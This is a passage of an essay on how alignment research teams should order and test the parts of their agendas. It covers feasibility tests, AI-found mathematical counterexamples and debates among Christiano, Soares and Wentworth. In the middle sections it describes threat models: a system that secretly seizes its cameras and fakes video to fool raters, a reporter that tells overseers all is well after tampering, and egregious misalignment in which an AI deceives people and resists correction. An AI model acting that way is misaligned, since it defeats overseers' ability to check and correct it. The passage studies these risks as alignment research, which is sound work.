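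Foghorn also had a cost estimate that moved as the team worked. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) analyses projects with visible progress like this. The best policy is to abandon the project if it falls too far short of its target or, where other approaches are available, to pay a fixed cost to start again with one of them. Many research problems have no equivalent of dollars per gallon, so the team has only its falling estimate of q, which may do little to prompt it to act. *For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions* (Long) summarises a behavioural study in which managers were more likely to abandon a project promptly after its value had dropped. A part that fails silently never produces a sudden drop. With p and λ at 0.5, q is 38% after one year, 27% after two, 18% after three and 12% after four, so no single year looks decisive.

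Reviewing the project constantly is unlikely to solve this. Long writes that more frequent reviews did not guarantee better outcomes, and Weitzman and colleagues suspect that three or four chances to stop are, in practice, as good as an unlimited number. A team could therefore schedule a few reviews and write down beforehand how low q must be for it to quit.

A team should recalculate if it becomes able to work faster. Suppose it has spent two years on the slow part from the earlier example, which still has a 45% chance of being possible. If better tools then raise λ from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, the part becomes worth up to four more years of work, even though it was not worth starting at the old rate.

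## Cheap tests of a part before building it

So far, the team in the three-part example has learned whether a part is possible only by trying to complete it. But C takes 18 months, and a much shorter test might show that it can't be done. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt calls such testing "de-risking" and recommends de-risking every part, as far as feasible, before completing any.

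His example is a researcher who wants to set up a dataset and then train a model on it. Both steps are slow and either could fail, and it looks as though the dataset has to come first. Before setting up the full dataset, the researcher can download a few thousand examples, read some of them and compute a few statistics. If the data are unsuitable, the researcher can try another dataset. After four unsuitable ones, it may be reasonable to conclude, without having trained a model, that no good dataset exists.

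A feasibility test is a cheap study of this kind, which can show a part to be impossible without building it.

### A three-month study of part C

Suppose that a three-month study would expose C as impossible 60% of the time when it is impossible, and would never condemn C if it is possible. C has an 80% chance of being impossible, so there is a 48% chance that the study will end the agenda. That is a failure probability of 0.16 per month of work, over three times B's, so the study should come before everything else. If C passes, its chance of success rises from 20% to 38.5%, and the team carries on with B, C and A in the same order as before. The expected work is

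3 + 0.52 × (6 + 0.7 × 18 + 0.7 × 0.385 × 12) = 14.4 months

compared with 20.3 months without the study. The agenda's chance of success is still 12.6%, because the study never stops a team that would have succeeded. It would be worth doing even if it took nearly nine months.

The same study would never be worth doing for A, because A is so likely to succeed that a three-month test would find a fatal flaw only 6% of the time. Even a one-month test would reduce the expected work by only about five days. Steinhardt's advice to test every part therefore makes most sense when the tests are very quick or the parts are doubtful.

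Real tests also sometimes indicate that a part is impossible when it is possible. If the study of C makes this mistake one time in ten, the agenda's chance of success falls to 11.3%. Expected work falls a little further, to 13.8 months, but only because the team sometimes gives up on an agenda that would have worked.

| Test of C | Chance that the agenda succeeds | Expected months of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
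| None | 12.6% | 20.3 |
| Three-month study, no false alarms | 12.6% | 14.4 |
| Three-month study, one false alarm in ten | 11.3% | 13.8 |
| Two one-month tests, no false alarms | 12.6% | 12.4 |
| Two one-month tests, one false alarm in ten each | 10.2% | 11.4 |

The last two rows assume that each short test detects an impossible C 40% of the time, independently of the other. Together they detect it 64% of the time, and the team can stop after the first test if it indicates that C is impossible. Two short tests can therefore be better than one long one, although each adds its own risk of a false alarm. The second test adds little if both can detect only the same flaw.

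Compared with no test, the three-month study with false alarms saves 6.5 months of work but lowers the chance of success by 1.3 percentage points. The study is worth doing if success is worth less than about 510 months of the team's work. The lost chance is equivalent to 2.5 months of work if success is worth 200 months, and 25 months if success is worth 2,000.

If success is worth 2,000 months of work, the team should ignore a bad result. C would still have a 4% chance of being possible, which gives the agenda a 2.5% chance of success. That chance is worth 50 months of work, and pursuing the agenda would take about 19. The three-month study is a waste because its result wouldn't change what the team does. To be worth doing, it would have to give a bad result for a possible C less than about 2.4% of the time. People who think solving alignment would be enormously valuable should therefore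 care more about avoiding false alarms than about catching every impossible part.

A fallback makes false alarms less harmful, because a team that wrongly gives up can still pursue the fallback. With an agenda worth 100 and a fallback worth 10, knowing for certain whether C is possible was worth 8. The study is worth 4.8 without false alarms and 3.7 with them, before counting the three months it takes.

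### Ways to make a test cheap

Suppose a system has three components that interact in complicated ways, and one of them is hard to build. One of Steinhardt's tools is to cheat by temporarily replacing that component with a version that looks up the right answers in the test data. The whole system's performance is then an upper limit on what it could achieve with a real version of the component. If that limit is too low, there is no point in building the component.

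A high ceiling doesn't show that anyone can build the component. Steinhardt therefore warns against cheating on the component the team doubts most, and suggests cheating on everything else. In the three-part example, the team would fake A and B and work on C. Even if C seems to depend on A, a fake A may be enough to start work on C.

A baseline, the opposite of a ceiling, is the performance of a simple or off-the-shelf method. Steinhardt finds that complicated methods often do worse than simple baselines, so it is worth measuring the baseline first. He also suggests starting with a slow, brute-force version of an algorithm if making it fast would be tedious but is clearly possible.

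Researchers can also test a simplified version of the problem. In some debate experiments, for example, a judge who knows less than the debaters stands in for a human overseeing a more capable system. For a theoretical part, researchers can run simulations to check whether a claim looks true before trying to prove it, or search for a small counterexample. If they find a counterexample to the final claim, they must give up or make stronger assumptions. More often, they find a counterexample to an intermediate step, which rules out that route to the claim but not the claim itself.

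Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, teaches a similar approach called "vectoring". As Miranda (2026) describes it, a researcher picks the one assumption that would make the project fail if it were false, then tests it with the experiment that takes the least work to answer the question. The researcher builds the simplest version that works of everything else, such as an interface drawn on paper. If one or two weeks of work can't give a preliminary answer, the question is too broad.

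One of Miranda's examples is a project on whether ordinary people also troll online when something provokes them. The researchers had about 16 million comments from CNN's website. Miranda thinks the right first step was to spend half an hour reading 30 comments that moderators had flagged, rather than to train a classifier to predict who would troll. Reading them could give the team a reason to doubt the hypothesis, though 30 comments are too few to establish it.

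In another example, researchers suspected that the sudden jumps in ability seen as language models grow came from how people measured ability. The cause might have been the scoring method, the small size of the tests, or gaps between the sizes of the models tested. Filling the gaps would have meant training models for at least a million dollars each, while changing the scoring meant altering one step of the evaluation. Miranda recommends starting with the scoring because it was the biggest uncertainty the team could attack immediately. So although the aim of vectoring is to find the biggest risk, in practice it also accounts for cost, as the ordering rule does.

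### What a failed attempt rules out

The easiest feasibility test is to try something and see whether it works. Steinhardt thinks a failure usually rules out only the implementation that was tried, perhaps 0.1% of the possible ones, rather than the whole approach. An approach with three steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 possible implementations, and the researcher may see no sign of success until all three steps are right.

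The unit distance problem shows how a sensible attempt can give a false alarm. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero (OpenAI, 2026).

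The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The disproof replaces these with numbers from more complicated systems, called number fields. This is a natural idea, but *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes why it looked unpromising. According to Will Sawin, who co-wrote the paper, the obvious first attempt is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it. This gives essentially Erdős's original bound whichever field one chooses, so trying other fields seems pointless. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and moved through a sequence of increasingly complicated fields.

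Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, but kept their complexity bounded. He had thought of letting it increase, but found the prospect "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Neither the calculation for a single field nor Tsimerman's attempt ruled out number fields, because ruling them out would have required a proof that no sequence of fields could beat the grid.

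An argument that rules out an approach has to cover every version of it, including those nobody has tried. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, provides an example. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

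In 1955 Magnus published a theorem about pairs of polynomials in two variables. If a pair satisfies the condition on the determinant and either polynomial has a prime degree, the map is reversible. This rules out any counterexample that uses x + x²y as one of its polynomials, because x + x²y has degree 3.

The theorem doesn't apply to three variables, and there is a three-variable counterexample containing x + x²y. But van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, recalls in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he at first assumed such a counterexample was too much to hope for.

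Steinhardt describes a way to get an argument as general as Magnus's. If a method of proof would work equally well with one assumption replaced by another, and the result is false under the replacement, the method can't be right. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out after two weeks. He now asks why each attempt failed, and treats pessimism about an approach as a reason to look for a proof that it can't work. If he can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic.

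This means a study of part C should end with a reason for its verdict. If C is possible, a study that consists of one failed attempt will probably still lead us to judge it impossible much more often than one time in ten.

### Conjectures that AI can test

When part of an agenda depends on a mathematical conjecture, a counterexample can save the work of trying to prove it. Looking for one used to require an expert willing to spend months on a search that would probably fail. AI has greatly reduced the effort this takes.

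OpenAI's model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture when the company ran it on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon and colleagues suggest that few people had seriously tried to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks most of the effort went into proving it because Erdős consistently believed it was true. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but had never thought to look for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group with the right expertise could have found one with about as much work as they spent studying the AI's solution, but they had no particular reason to try.

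Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that checking this takes only a brief calculation, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. A typical map of this kind would have to satisfy about 1,300 equations with only 120 adjustable coefficients per polynomial. A mathematician quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* cautioned that the search took some skill from the user, not just a one-line prompt.

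Another mathematician in the same article, Andrew Blumberg, was less impressed because a counterexample ends an argument without explaining much. Ending the argument is already very useful to a team deciding whether to spend 18 months on a proof. But Blumberg's point matters when the team decides what to do next, because the team has to understand why the counterexample works to know whether a weaker statement could still be true. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, remains open in two variables, and a team that needed only that case would have no reason to stop.

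These successes don't show how often an attempt will succeed, because people mostly announce the ones that do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides a better measure. It gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures selected in advance, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The best model, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, settled two, at about $10,000 each. Its other 66 attempts produced neither a proof nor a disproof. Further attempts with the same model brought the total to five, but by then the computing had cost over $220,000.

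Even at that success rate, an attempt can be a good first step. Suppose that C depends on a conjecture and that, if C is impossible, a $300 attempt has a 3% chance of showing it. If a month of the team's work costs $15,000, then $300 is about half a day's work, or 0.02 months. The failure probability per month of work is about 1.2 (0.024 divided by 0.02), more than seven times that of the three-month study. The team should make the attempt first, but an inconclusive result would raise C's chance of being possible only from 20% to 20.5%.

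The odds for a new conjecture could be better. Bloom chose the 68 for their difficulty and interest, and mathematicians had already worked on most of them for decades. A conjecture that an alignment team wrote last month has had no such scrutiny, so it is more likely to have a flaw that is easy to find.

It also helps to know whether to look for a proof or a disproof. After the unit distance disproof, researchers gave the problem to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without internet access, it independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. In *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), a chatbot was told that the Jacobian conjecture was false and disproved a related conjecture, with no human help after the first prompt. In both cases somebody already had good reason to expect a counterexample. A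 team probably believes its own conjectures and lacks that advantage, so it should ask for disproofs as well as proofs.

### Stating the part precisely

An AI system can look for a counterexample only if the team can state what would count as one. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Writing the proof in Lean largely removes this risk, because a program checks it. But the program can't check whether the formal statement means what the team intended, so a badly written statement can still cause a false alarm.

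Even in ordinary mathematics, the answer to a question can depend on the definition of a word. Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. A team that used the wrong definition could have abandoned a part of its agenda that was possible, or built on one that was false.

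Another problem, number 728, was worded so vaguely on Bloom's website that when an AI system first solved a version of it, nobody was sure whether Erdős had meant that version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the system then solved the intended version too. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, part of Bloom's work on the website was choosing the most sensible version of each ambiguous problem.

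Most parts of alignment agendas are stated much less precisely than an Erdős problem. A few researchers have written parts of their agendas as conjectures, as the Alignment Research Center did with its no-coincidence conjecture. But the most doubtful claim in the debate plan depends on evidence that the system did not avoid good strategies during training. To turn this into a conjecture, someone would have to define a good strategy, what counts as avoiding one, and what evidence an overseer could see. A counterexample would be informative only if those definitions captured what matters about real systems.

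Finding the right statement can be harder than proving it. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds this is often true of the crucial steps in his own work. A team might therefore spend most of a three-month study of a theoretical part writing and revising definitions, with AI attempts at a disproof taking a few days at a time. An early counterexample may show only that a definition was careless, and the team should then correct the definition and try again. If every reasonable correction fails for the same reason, the team may be close to an argument that rules out the approach.

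## How researchers decide which part is the doubtful one

In the three-part example, the team starts with the probabilities. In a real agenda, somebody has to estimate them, and experienced researchers looking at the same plans disagree about which part is likely to fail. Some look for a specific way a plan could go wrong. Others already have a view of where the difficulty lies and distrust any plan that doesn't address it.

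### Looking for a story in which the plan fails

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a search of the first kind. He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a training method, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces such a system. If he finds one, he repairs or replaces the method and looks for a story in which the new version fails. He also rejects a method if a system trained with it couldn't compete with one trained without it.

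One of Christiano's examples is a system that observes the world through cameras. A model predicts the video that would follow from any plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. In his failure story, the model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans would take control of the cameras through steps that no rater would notice, and a faked video can look better than anything that could really happen, so the system chooses a plan that fakes the video.

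Giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed, as debate tries to do, may not solve the problem. The system may know things that never appear on camera, such as what code a computer is running. It learned them through an enormous search during training, which may be impossible to break into steps small enough for an assistant to handle. If so, the raters still can't tell a good plan from a faked video.

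Christiano's next repair was to search only for models of the world that people can understand. He then imagined a counterexample, a model that predicts everything by simulating atoms. People could use it to predict the video without learning which atoms make up a camera or a person. This counterexample was inconsistent, because no computer can simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer itself. But the same problem arose in a more realistic version, where the system's concepts are unfamiliar to people, and Christiano went back to looking for a repair.

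By then the stories had converged on one difficulty, getting a system to tell people what it knows. ARC published a report on this later in 2021, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The aim is to train a component, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the system knows. The people training it can check only the answers they could have worked out themselves. A reporter could get all of those right by predicting what a person would believe after watching the video, without drawing on what the system knows. If someone has tampered with the cameras, this reporter will answer that all is well.

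A part therefore counts as doubtful under this method when repeated repairs run into much the same story. The method doesn't estimate how likely the part is to fail. Christiano thinks the faked video is fairly likely eventually but far from certain, and he still rejects the training method. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how compelling a story has to be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

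Even with such a low bar, researchers can take years to act on a story. Shah recalled that in about 2016 people were already objecting that AI assistants would not help someone who knows only one language to judge a translation. He saw Christiano's later story about hidden knowledge as mostly a clearer and more general form of that objection. Christiano said that until mid-2017 he still thought the approach might work without many big changes. He had also paused his theory work to help with applied work, which explains part of the delay, but deciding how much the story mattered was evidently harder than finding it.

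### What Christiano expects to learn if he fails

In 2021 Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. He said the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. He therefore expected that even a failed search would probably yield some "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment feels inevitable.

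If he is right, researchers will be able to tell if this part of the agenda is impossible. Suppose a part has a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, takes the team two years on average to solve. If nothing ever reveals that an impossible part is impossible, the team has only a 43% chance of a definite answer within four years. If hard cases reveal an impossible part as quickly as solutions reveal a possible one, the chance is 86%. A year without either result is then not evidence that the part is impossible, because it is equally likely whether the part is possible or not.

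A hard case is weaker than a proof of impossibility because people can disagree about whether it could happen. Christiano calls his problem incredibly imprecise, since it depends on what counts as a plausible story. He points out that modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that exact definitions came later.

### Assuming the worst about the world

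Christiano looks for methods that would work whatever neural networks turn out to learn. This worst-case assumption is easy to confuse with riskiest-first. The assumption is about how future systems behave, while riskiest-first is about the order of work, so a team could adopt either without the other. For example, it could assume the worst about AI systems and still spend its first year on the easiest part of its agenda.

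The two can even conflict. Suppose each part of the three-part agenda has a plausible failure story. Under the worst-case assumption, all three parts are certain to fail in their present form. The ordering rule can then rank them only by length, which gives B, A, C and puts the most doubtful part last. To choose an order, the team has to go back to asking how likely each story is.

Christiano makes the assumption because it lets him work quickly. Thinking of one story in which a method fails is often easier than working out how the method will behave in practice, and he can use very simple imaginary cases. A failure story is therefore a very quick test of feasibility, but it has a high rate of false alarms because it rules out methods that would probably have worked. These false alarms do little harm when researchers respond by trying to repair the method, but they would do much more if a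 team took each story as a reason to give up.

He didn't think other work should wait for theory. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, and he wanted experiments to continue in parallel, partly because they might reveal problems nobody had imagined.

### Soares's test for other people's plans

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, starts with a view of where plans will fail. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he calls the central difficulty the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on, but that its alignment will not carry over. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but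 people invented birth control once they became capable enough.

Soares goes through more than a dozen plans and asks whether each would help with this problem if it succeeded. He has two main objections to eliciting latent knowledge. First, the system may gain its new abilities through something other than gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a network in small steps, so researchers may not be able to train out the bad behaviour they find. Second, the system's concepts may suddenly become too strange for the reporter to interpret. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and researchers would then need a way to keep it honest.

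Soares counts at least nine of the approaches as either assuming the difficulty away or hoping to avoid it. About two might make systems slightly safer if someone else solved the main problem. About three, all supported by MIRI, address part of that problem, and one or two more could help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. Most of the post consists of imagined conversations, and Soares admits that he showed few of them to the people involved and has probably misunderstood some of the plans. The work on truthful AI is one of the nine, and one of its co-authors replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part, which they didn't yet see clearly enough to work on directly.

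Soares's test takes even less work than Christiano's because researchers can use it to dismiss a plan before anyone works out the details. But if the sharp left turn won't happen, the test will lead them to wrongly doubt most of the field's work.

Several of the people he criticised doubted that. Richard Ngo, for example, gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right. People who agree on how hard the problem would be can therefore disagree about when to work on it. Suppose the problem would take 18 months to settle and, if it arises, has an 80% chance of being impossible to solve. For someone who is 90% sure it will arise, the failure probability per month of work is 0.04, close to that of part C. For someone who puts the chance at 20%, it is 0.009, close to that of part A.

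Soares doesn't expect researchers to get much more evidence about whether the sharp left turn is likely before it happens. His view doesn't imply that language models will find ethical questions harder than other questions, so their success with ethical questions wouldn't reassure him. If he is right, there is no easy way to test for the turn in advance, and researchers who wait for a test will wait too long.

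Soares calls his hard bit "normally hard" and blames the poor outlook on how few people are working on it. His reason for starting there is neglect, and he does not claim that it is the part most likely to be impossible. The ordering rule misses this reason because it treats a part's chance of success as fixed. If the chance is low mainly because of neglect, the main benefit of working on the part is that it raises that chance.

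### Parts that many agendas share

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth similarly advises researchers to tackle the "Hamming problems", the most important problems in a field. They are named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask his colleagues what those problems were. Wentworth thinks simple ideas are worth trying mainly because their failures show where the Hard Parts are. Once researchers know the Hard Parts well enough to avoid them, they learn little from trying more simple ideas.

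His own candidates are understanding agency in general (roughly, what it takes for something to pursue goals) and understanding what happens inside neural networks. He says that people who try to avoid such problems, for example by leaving them to a future AI system, tend to lose several years and bring the field no closer to solving them. He also thinks this is why alignment research rarely builds on earlier work. He may be right, but another reason might be that the field is young and its object of study keeps changing.

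How he chooses problems gives a further argument for his advice. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, his regular account of his strategy, he treats plans as possible routes and focuses on bottlenecks that many of them share. If the fallback in the three-part example also needs C, learning that C is impossible doesn't help in choosing between the original plan and the fallback, because both would fail.

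But C should still come first. If failures appear only at the end of a part, a team that starts with B will spend 24 months on B and C, because it needs C whether or not B works. A team that starts with C will spend 19.2 months on average, since it can skip B if C is impossible. Without the shared fallback, starting with B was slightly better, at 18.6 months. In general, a part that every agenda needs should come before the parts that only one needs, even if it is quite likely to succeed. So although Wentworth's advice resembles riskiest-first, following it can mean starting with a different part.

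This approach also requires that different researchers' plans share the part. Soares and Wentworth both believe they have found such parts, but many of the researchers Soares criticises think their plans can do without them.

### A general sense of difficulty or a concrete obstacle

The disagreement between MIRI and Christiano is older than Soares's post. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that MIRI thought some of his approaches merely obscured the core difficulty of alignment, while he was not yet convinced that there was a deep core.

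In a comment replying to Soares, Christiano recommended finding the hardest concrete difficulties that researchers can understand and trying to make progress on them, even if other difficulties will probably arise later. He thought Soares was relying on a rough sense of the hard part that had not yet been tested much against reality or formal reasoning, and that was probably too imprecise to guide research priorities.

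Christiano also considered the objection that abilities might not come from gradient descent. A system might, for instance, search for good strategies internally, work out better ways to think, or invent new learning algorithms. He thought some of these possibilities posed real problems, but he saw none that ruled out his approach. He asked for a specific description of what a system might be thinking that would make eliciting its knowledge impossible.

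Wentworth objected that this assumes the hard part can already be stated concretely. If stating it is the hard part, a researcher who works only on concrete problems will never reach it. He argued that the same bottleneck tends to appear in many plans, and that researchers should notice the pattern and try to make it precise, rather than ignore it until someone else has.

Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that a researcher should be able to give examples of the difficulty and show where it defeats particular plans, not that it had to be formal. He agreed that a pattern across many failures would be good evidence, but said the sharp left turn didn't come from such a pattern, because existing plans fail for more basic reasons. Wentworth had also complained that working this way ignores dangers nobody has thought of yet. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer not to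 bother fixing a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard, though he admitted this wasn't a fair summary of Wentworth's view.

Christiano also said that ARC tries to look at a whole plan and work on the step most likely to fail. He and Soares therefore agree about starting with the riskiest step, but disagree about what evidence should decide which step that is. Christiano conceded that his method would have a serious problem if there were a good argument that plans will fail, but nobody could turn that argument into a concrete story. He hadn't seen such an argument, but wanted to.

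Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it. Elsewhere he maintained that his own approach was better because it used intuitive patterns as well as concrete failures. But the patterns help only if they are reliable, and a pattern that someone noticed in plans they already distrusted may not be. Christiano's request for an example is a reasonable check. But if such examples would be hard to describe even when the danger is real, a team that can't produce one straight away should lower its estimate of the danger only a little.

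### Trying to prove both answers

Researchers in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together, have long dealt with tasks that might be impossible. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989), Nancy Lynch writes that she and her colleagues often alternated between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists, switching whenever they got stuck. She advises against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task may turn out to be possible. Her impossibility results include proofs that a task can't be done within certain resource limits, which resemble Christiano's rule against uncompetitive methods.

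Alternating between designing algorithms and trying to prove impossibility helps a team judge a doubtful part, because each failure suggests what to try on the other side. If every algorithm breaks in the same situation, that situation may be the basis for an impossibility proof. If the proof keeps needing an extra assumption, an algorithm that violates that assumption might work. Christiano's method is similar. When he can't find another repair, he tries to combine his failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible.

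A commenter on Wentworth's principles suggested trying to prove that a Hard Part is impossible if it seems it might be. A successful proof often shows only that researchers need to restate the problem. The commenter gave the example of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Theorists have shown that no proof that ignores how algorithms work inside can settle this question. The result leaves the question open but saves people from spending years on proofs of that kind.

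### What would show whose judgement was better

The failure of a plan such as eliciting latent knowledge wouldn't by itself favour either side, because Christiano also gave his search at best an even chance of success. The reason for the failure would be more informative. If researchers found a reporter that worked during training but failed once the system's abilities had grown by another route, Soares would have been right about which part to doubt. If they couldn't find one that worked even under ordinary gradient descent, Christiano would have been right to start with the more basic problem, though the sharp left turn might still have been a problem later.

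Evidence against Soares's view would have to come from systems that quickly gain broad new abilities and stay aligned. Good behaviour by systems that have made no such jump is weak evidence, since he would expect it too. Christiano's search could succeed by producing either a method that survives years of attempts to find a failure story or a hard case that convinces people who had hoped for a solution. Work at ARC has since turned to questions with clearer answers, such as whether one can estimate a neural network's average output from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs.

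Wentworth's judgement has barely changed. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he still wants to resolve basic confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to interpret AI systems reliably, and then redirect a system towards a good goal found among its own concepts. A diagnosis may stay the same for years because it was right from the start, or because nobody tested it in a way that could have proved it wrong. One test would be whether people pursuing quite different plans find results about agency and abstraction useful. This would distinguish a bottleneck shared by several agendas from a problem specific to his own.

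All of these tests could take years, and a team has to choose sooner. It can ask people who disagree to write down which part they expect to fail, how likely that is, and what they would expect to see first if it did. If their estimates put the parts in the same order, the team can start work without resolving the disagreement. If not, it should look for a quick test of the assumption they disagree about. If nobody can think of one, as may be true of the sharp left turn, the team should be suspicious of any very confident estimate, including a reassuring one.

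## When starting with the easier parts is better

A team can have good reason to begin with A even if it agrees that C is the part most likely to fail. The ordering rule assumes that each part's length and chance of success are fixed, and that the agenda is worthless unless every part works. Any of these assumptions can be wrong in a real agenda.

### Easy work that helps with the hard part

Work on A may produce tools or ideas that make C quicker. Suppose that finishing A cuts C from 18 months to x, and that failures show up only at the end of a part. The best order so far has been B, C, A, with 20.3 months of expected work. If the team does A before C instead, the expected work is

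6 + 0.7 × 12 + 0.63 × x = 14.4 + 0.63x

This is less than 20.3 if x is under about 9.3 months. So A should come before C only if doing A first roughly halves the time C takes. If it cuts that time to less than 4.9 months, A should come before B as well.

Working on A might instead show whether C is possible. If finishing A had a 60% chance of revealing that C is impossible when it is, doing A before C would take about as much work as doing it after. The three-month study of C had the same detection rate and reduced the expected work to 14.4 months. A year on A is therefore a poor test of C unless the team can't think of a shorter one.

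A much smaller effect is enough if A makes the team more likely to solve C. If success is worth 200 months of the team's work, A should come first if it raises the chance of solving C from 20% to just over 24%. If success is worth 2,000 months, a rise to 20.4% is enough. But A can raise that chance only if some of the 80% chance of failure comes from the team's own limits, because skill gained on A can't help if C is impossible.

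One can distinguish such work from the avoidance that Mayer warns against in *Focus on the Hardest Part First* by asking what the team would do if it learned that A was no use for C. A team working on A in order to reach C would stop, and even if A were useful, it would do only as much of A as C requires. A team avoiding C would keep working on A and would probably find more of it to refine.

In the comments, Mayer also suggested splitting each large problem into smaller ones until the team can see how to solve every piece. At each step, the team chooses which problem to split next, and ideally no hardest part remains. Another commenter recommended solving easier versions of the hard part to build tools and intuition. Mayer considered this compatible with the post, and it is, because solving an easier version of the hard part is still work on it.

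### Parts the agenda can do without

The commenter who brought up the childcare marketplace had a broader objection. When A and B are manageable and C is a frightening mess, the commenter thinks a team should first ask whether there is any reason to think the whole problem is solvable. Even if there is, the team should go straight for C only if it can't get most of the value without C and can't easily check that its approaches to A and B work in practice. The commenter thinks these conditions are almost never all met.

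In the marketplace example, A is balancing the marketing to parents and daycares in each area, and B is checking that every provider has a licence and insurance. C is making sure that the places shown to parents are always available and that everyone can use the system at any time, even when their internet connection fails. C conflicts with the CAP theorem, which Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. When a network breaks into pieces that can't communicate, no system can guarantee everyone both up-to-date data and continued access. If a daycare goes offline with one place left, the company has to either refuse bookings until the daycare reconnects or risk promising the place to two children.

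C is therefore impossible as stated, but engineers work around this. Serious breaks are rare, and a few lost or conflicting bookings are usually tolerable. A founder who gave up after learning that C was impossible would have abandoned a good business.

This is a good reason to ask whether a hard part is necessary, but a weaker reason to leave it until later. A founder who looked at C first might find the theorem in an afternoon and relax the requirement before anyone built a booking system around it.

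Mayer replied that alignment, unlike the marketplace, normally needs every part on the list, so quick checks of A and B don't help much. A quick check can still save work, but not much on a part as likely to succeed as A.

The commenter's alignment version of C was the principal-agent problem. The commenter agreed that solving it would mostly solve alignment, but this was a reason to doubt that anyone could. Much of the world economy is spent on limiting the harm done by agents whom people can't fully trust, so a robust solution would be worth trillions of dollars, yet nobody has found one. The commenter expected a typical attempt to produce nothing of value, but thought A and B might strengthen a partial solution to C or combine with an alternative to it.

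A list can contain only necessary parts without being the only list that works, because A and B might succeed with something else in place of C. Suppose there are several independent candidates for C, each taking 18 months with a 20% chance of working, and the team tries them in turn until one works. With three candidates, the team should still try them before doing A, but with four, the chance that at least one works is 59%, and A should come first.

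The best order changes much more easily if A and B are worth something by themselves. Doing A before C adds about 5.5 months of expected work and gives the team a 50% chance of ending up with A and B but not C. The extra work is worthwhile if A and B alone are worth more than about 11 months of work (5.5 divided by 0.5), only about 5% of the value of an agenda worth 200 months.

Mayer, who regards alignment as all-or-nothing, would value partial solutions at roughly zero. The commenter suspected that the disagreement depended on whether a single self-improving AI system could take control of everything. If no single system can, partial solutions could prevent much harm. They could also have negative value if finishing parts A and B gave a company the confidence to deploy a system that still needed part C.

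### When nobody knows how to attack the hard part

Hamming himself thought a problem is important because you have a reasonable way to attack it, not because of the consequences of solving it. A commenter on Mayer's post quoted this line to balance the post's advice. If nobody has a reasonable attack on C, the team may learn very little from spending a year on it.

Theorists who would like to settle the P versus NP problem work on questions that look only distantly related to it, because they have proofs that whole classes of methods can't settle it. In algebraic complexity, for example, they study how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. They expect to have to answer some of these questions before P versus NP, or along with it, even though the answers alone wouldn't settle P versus NP.

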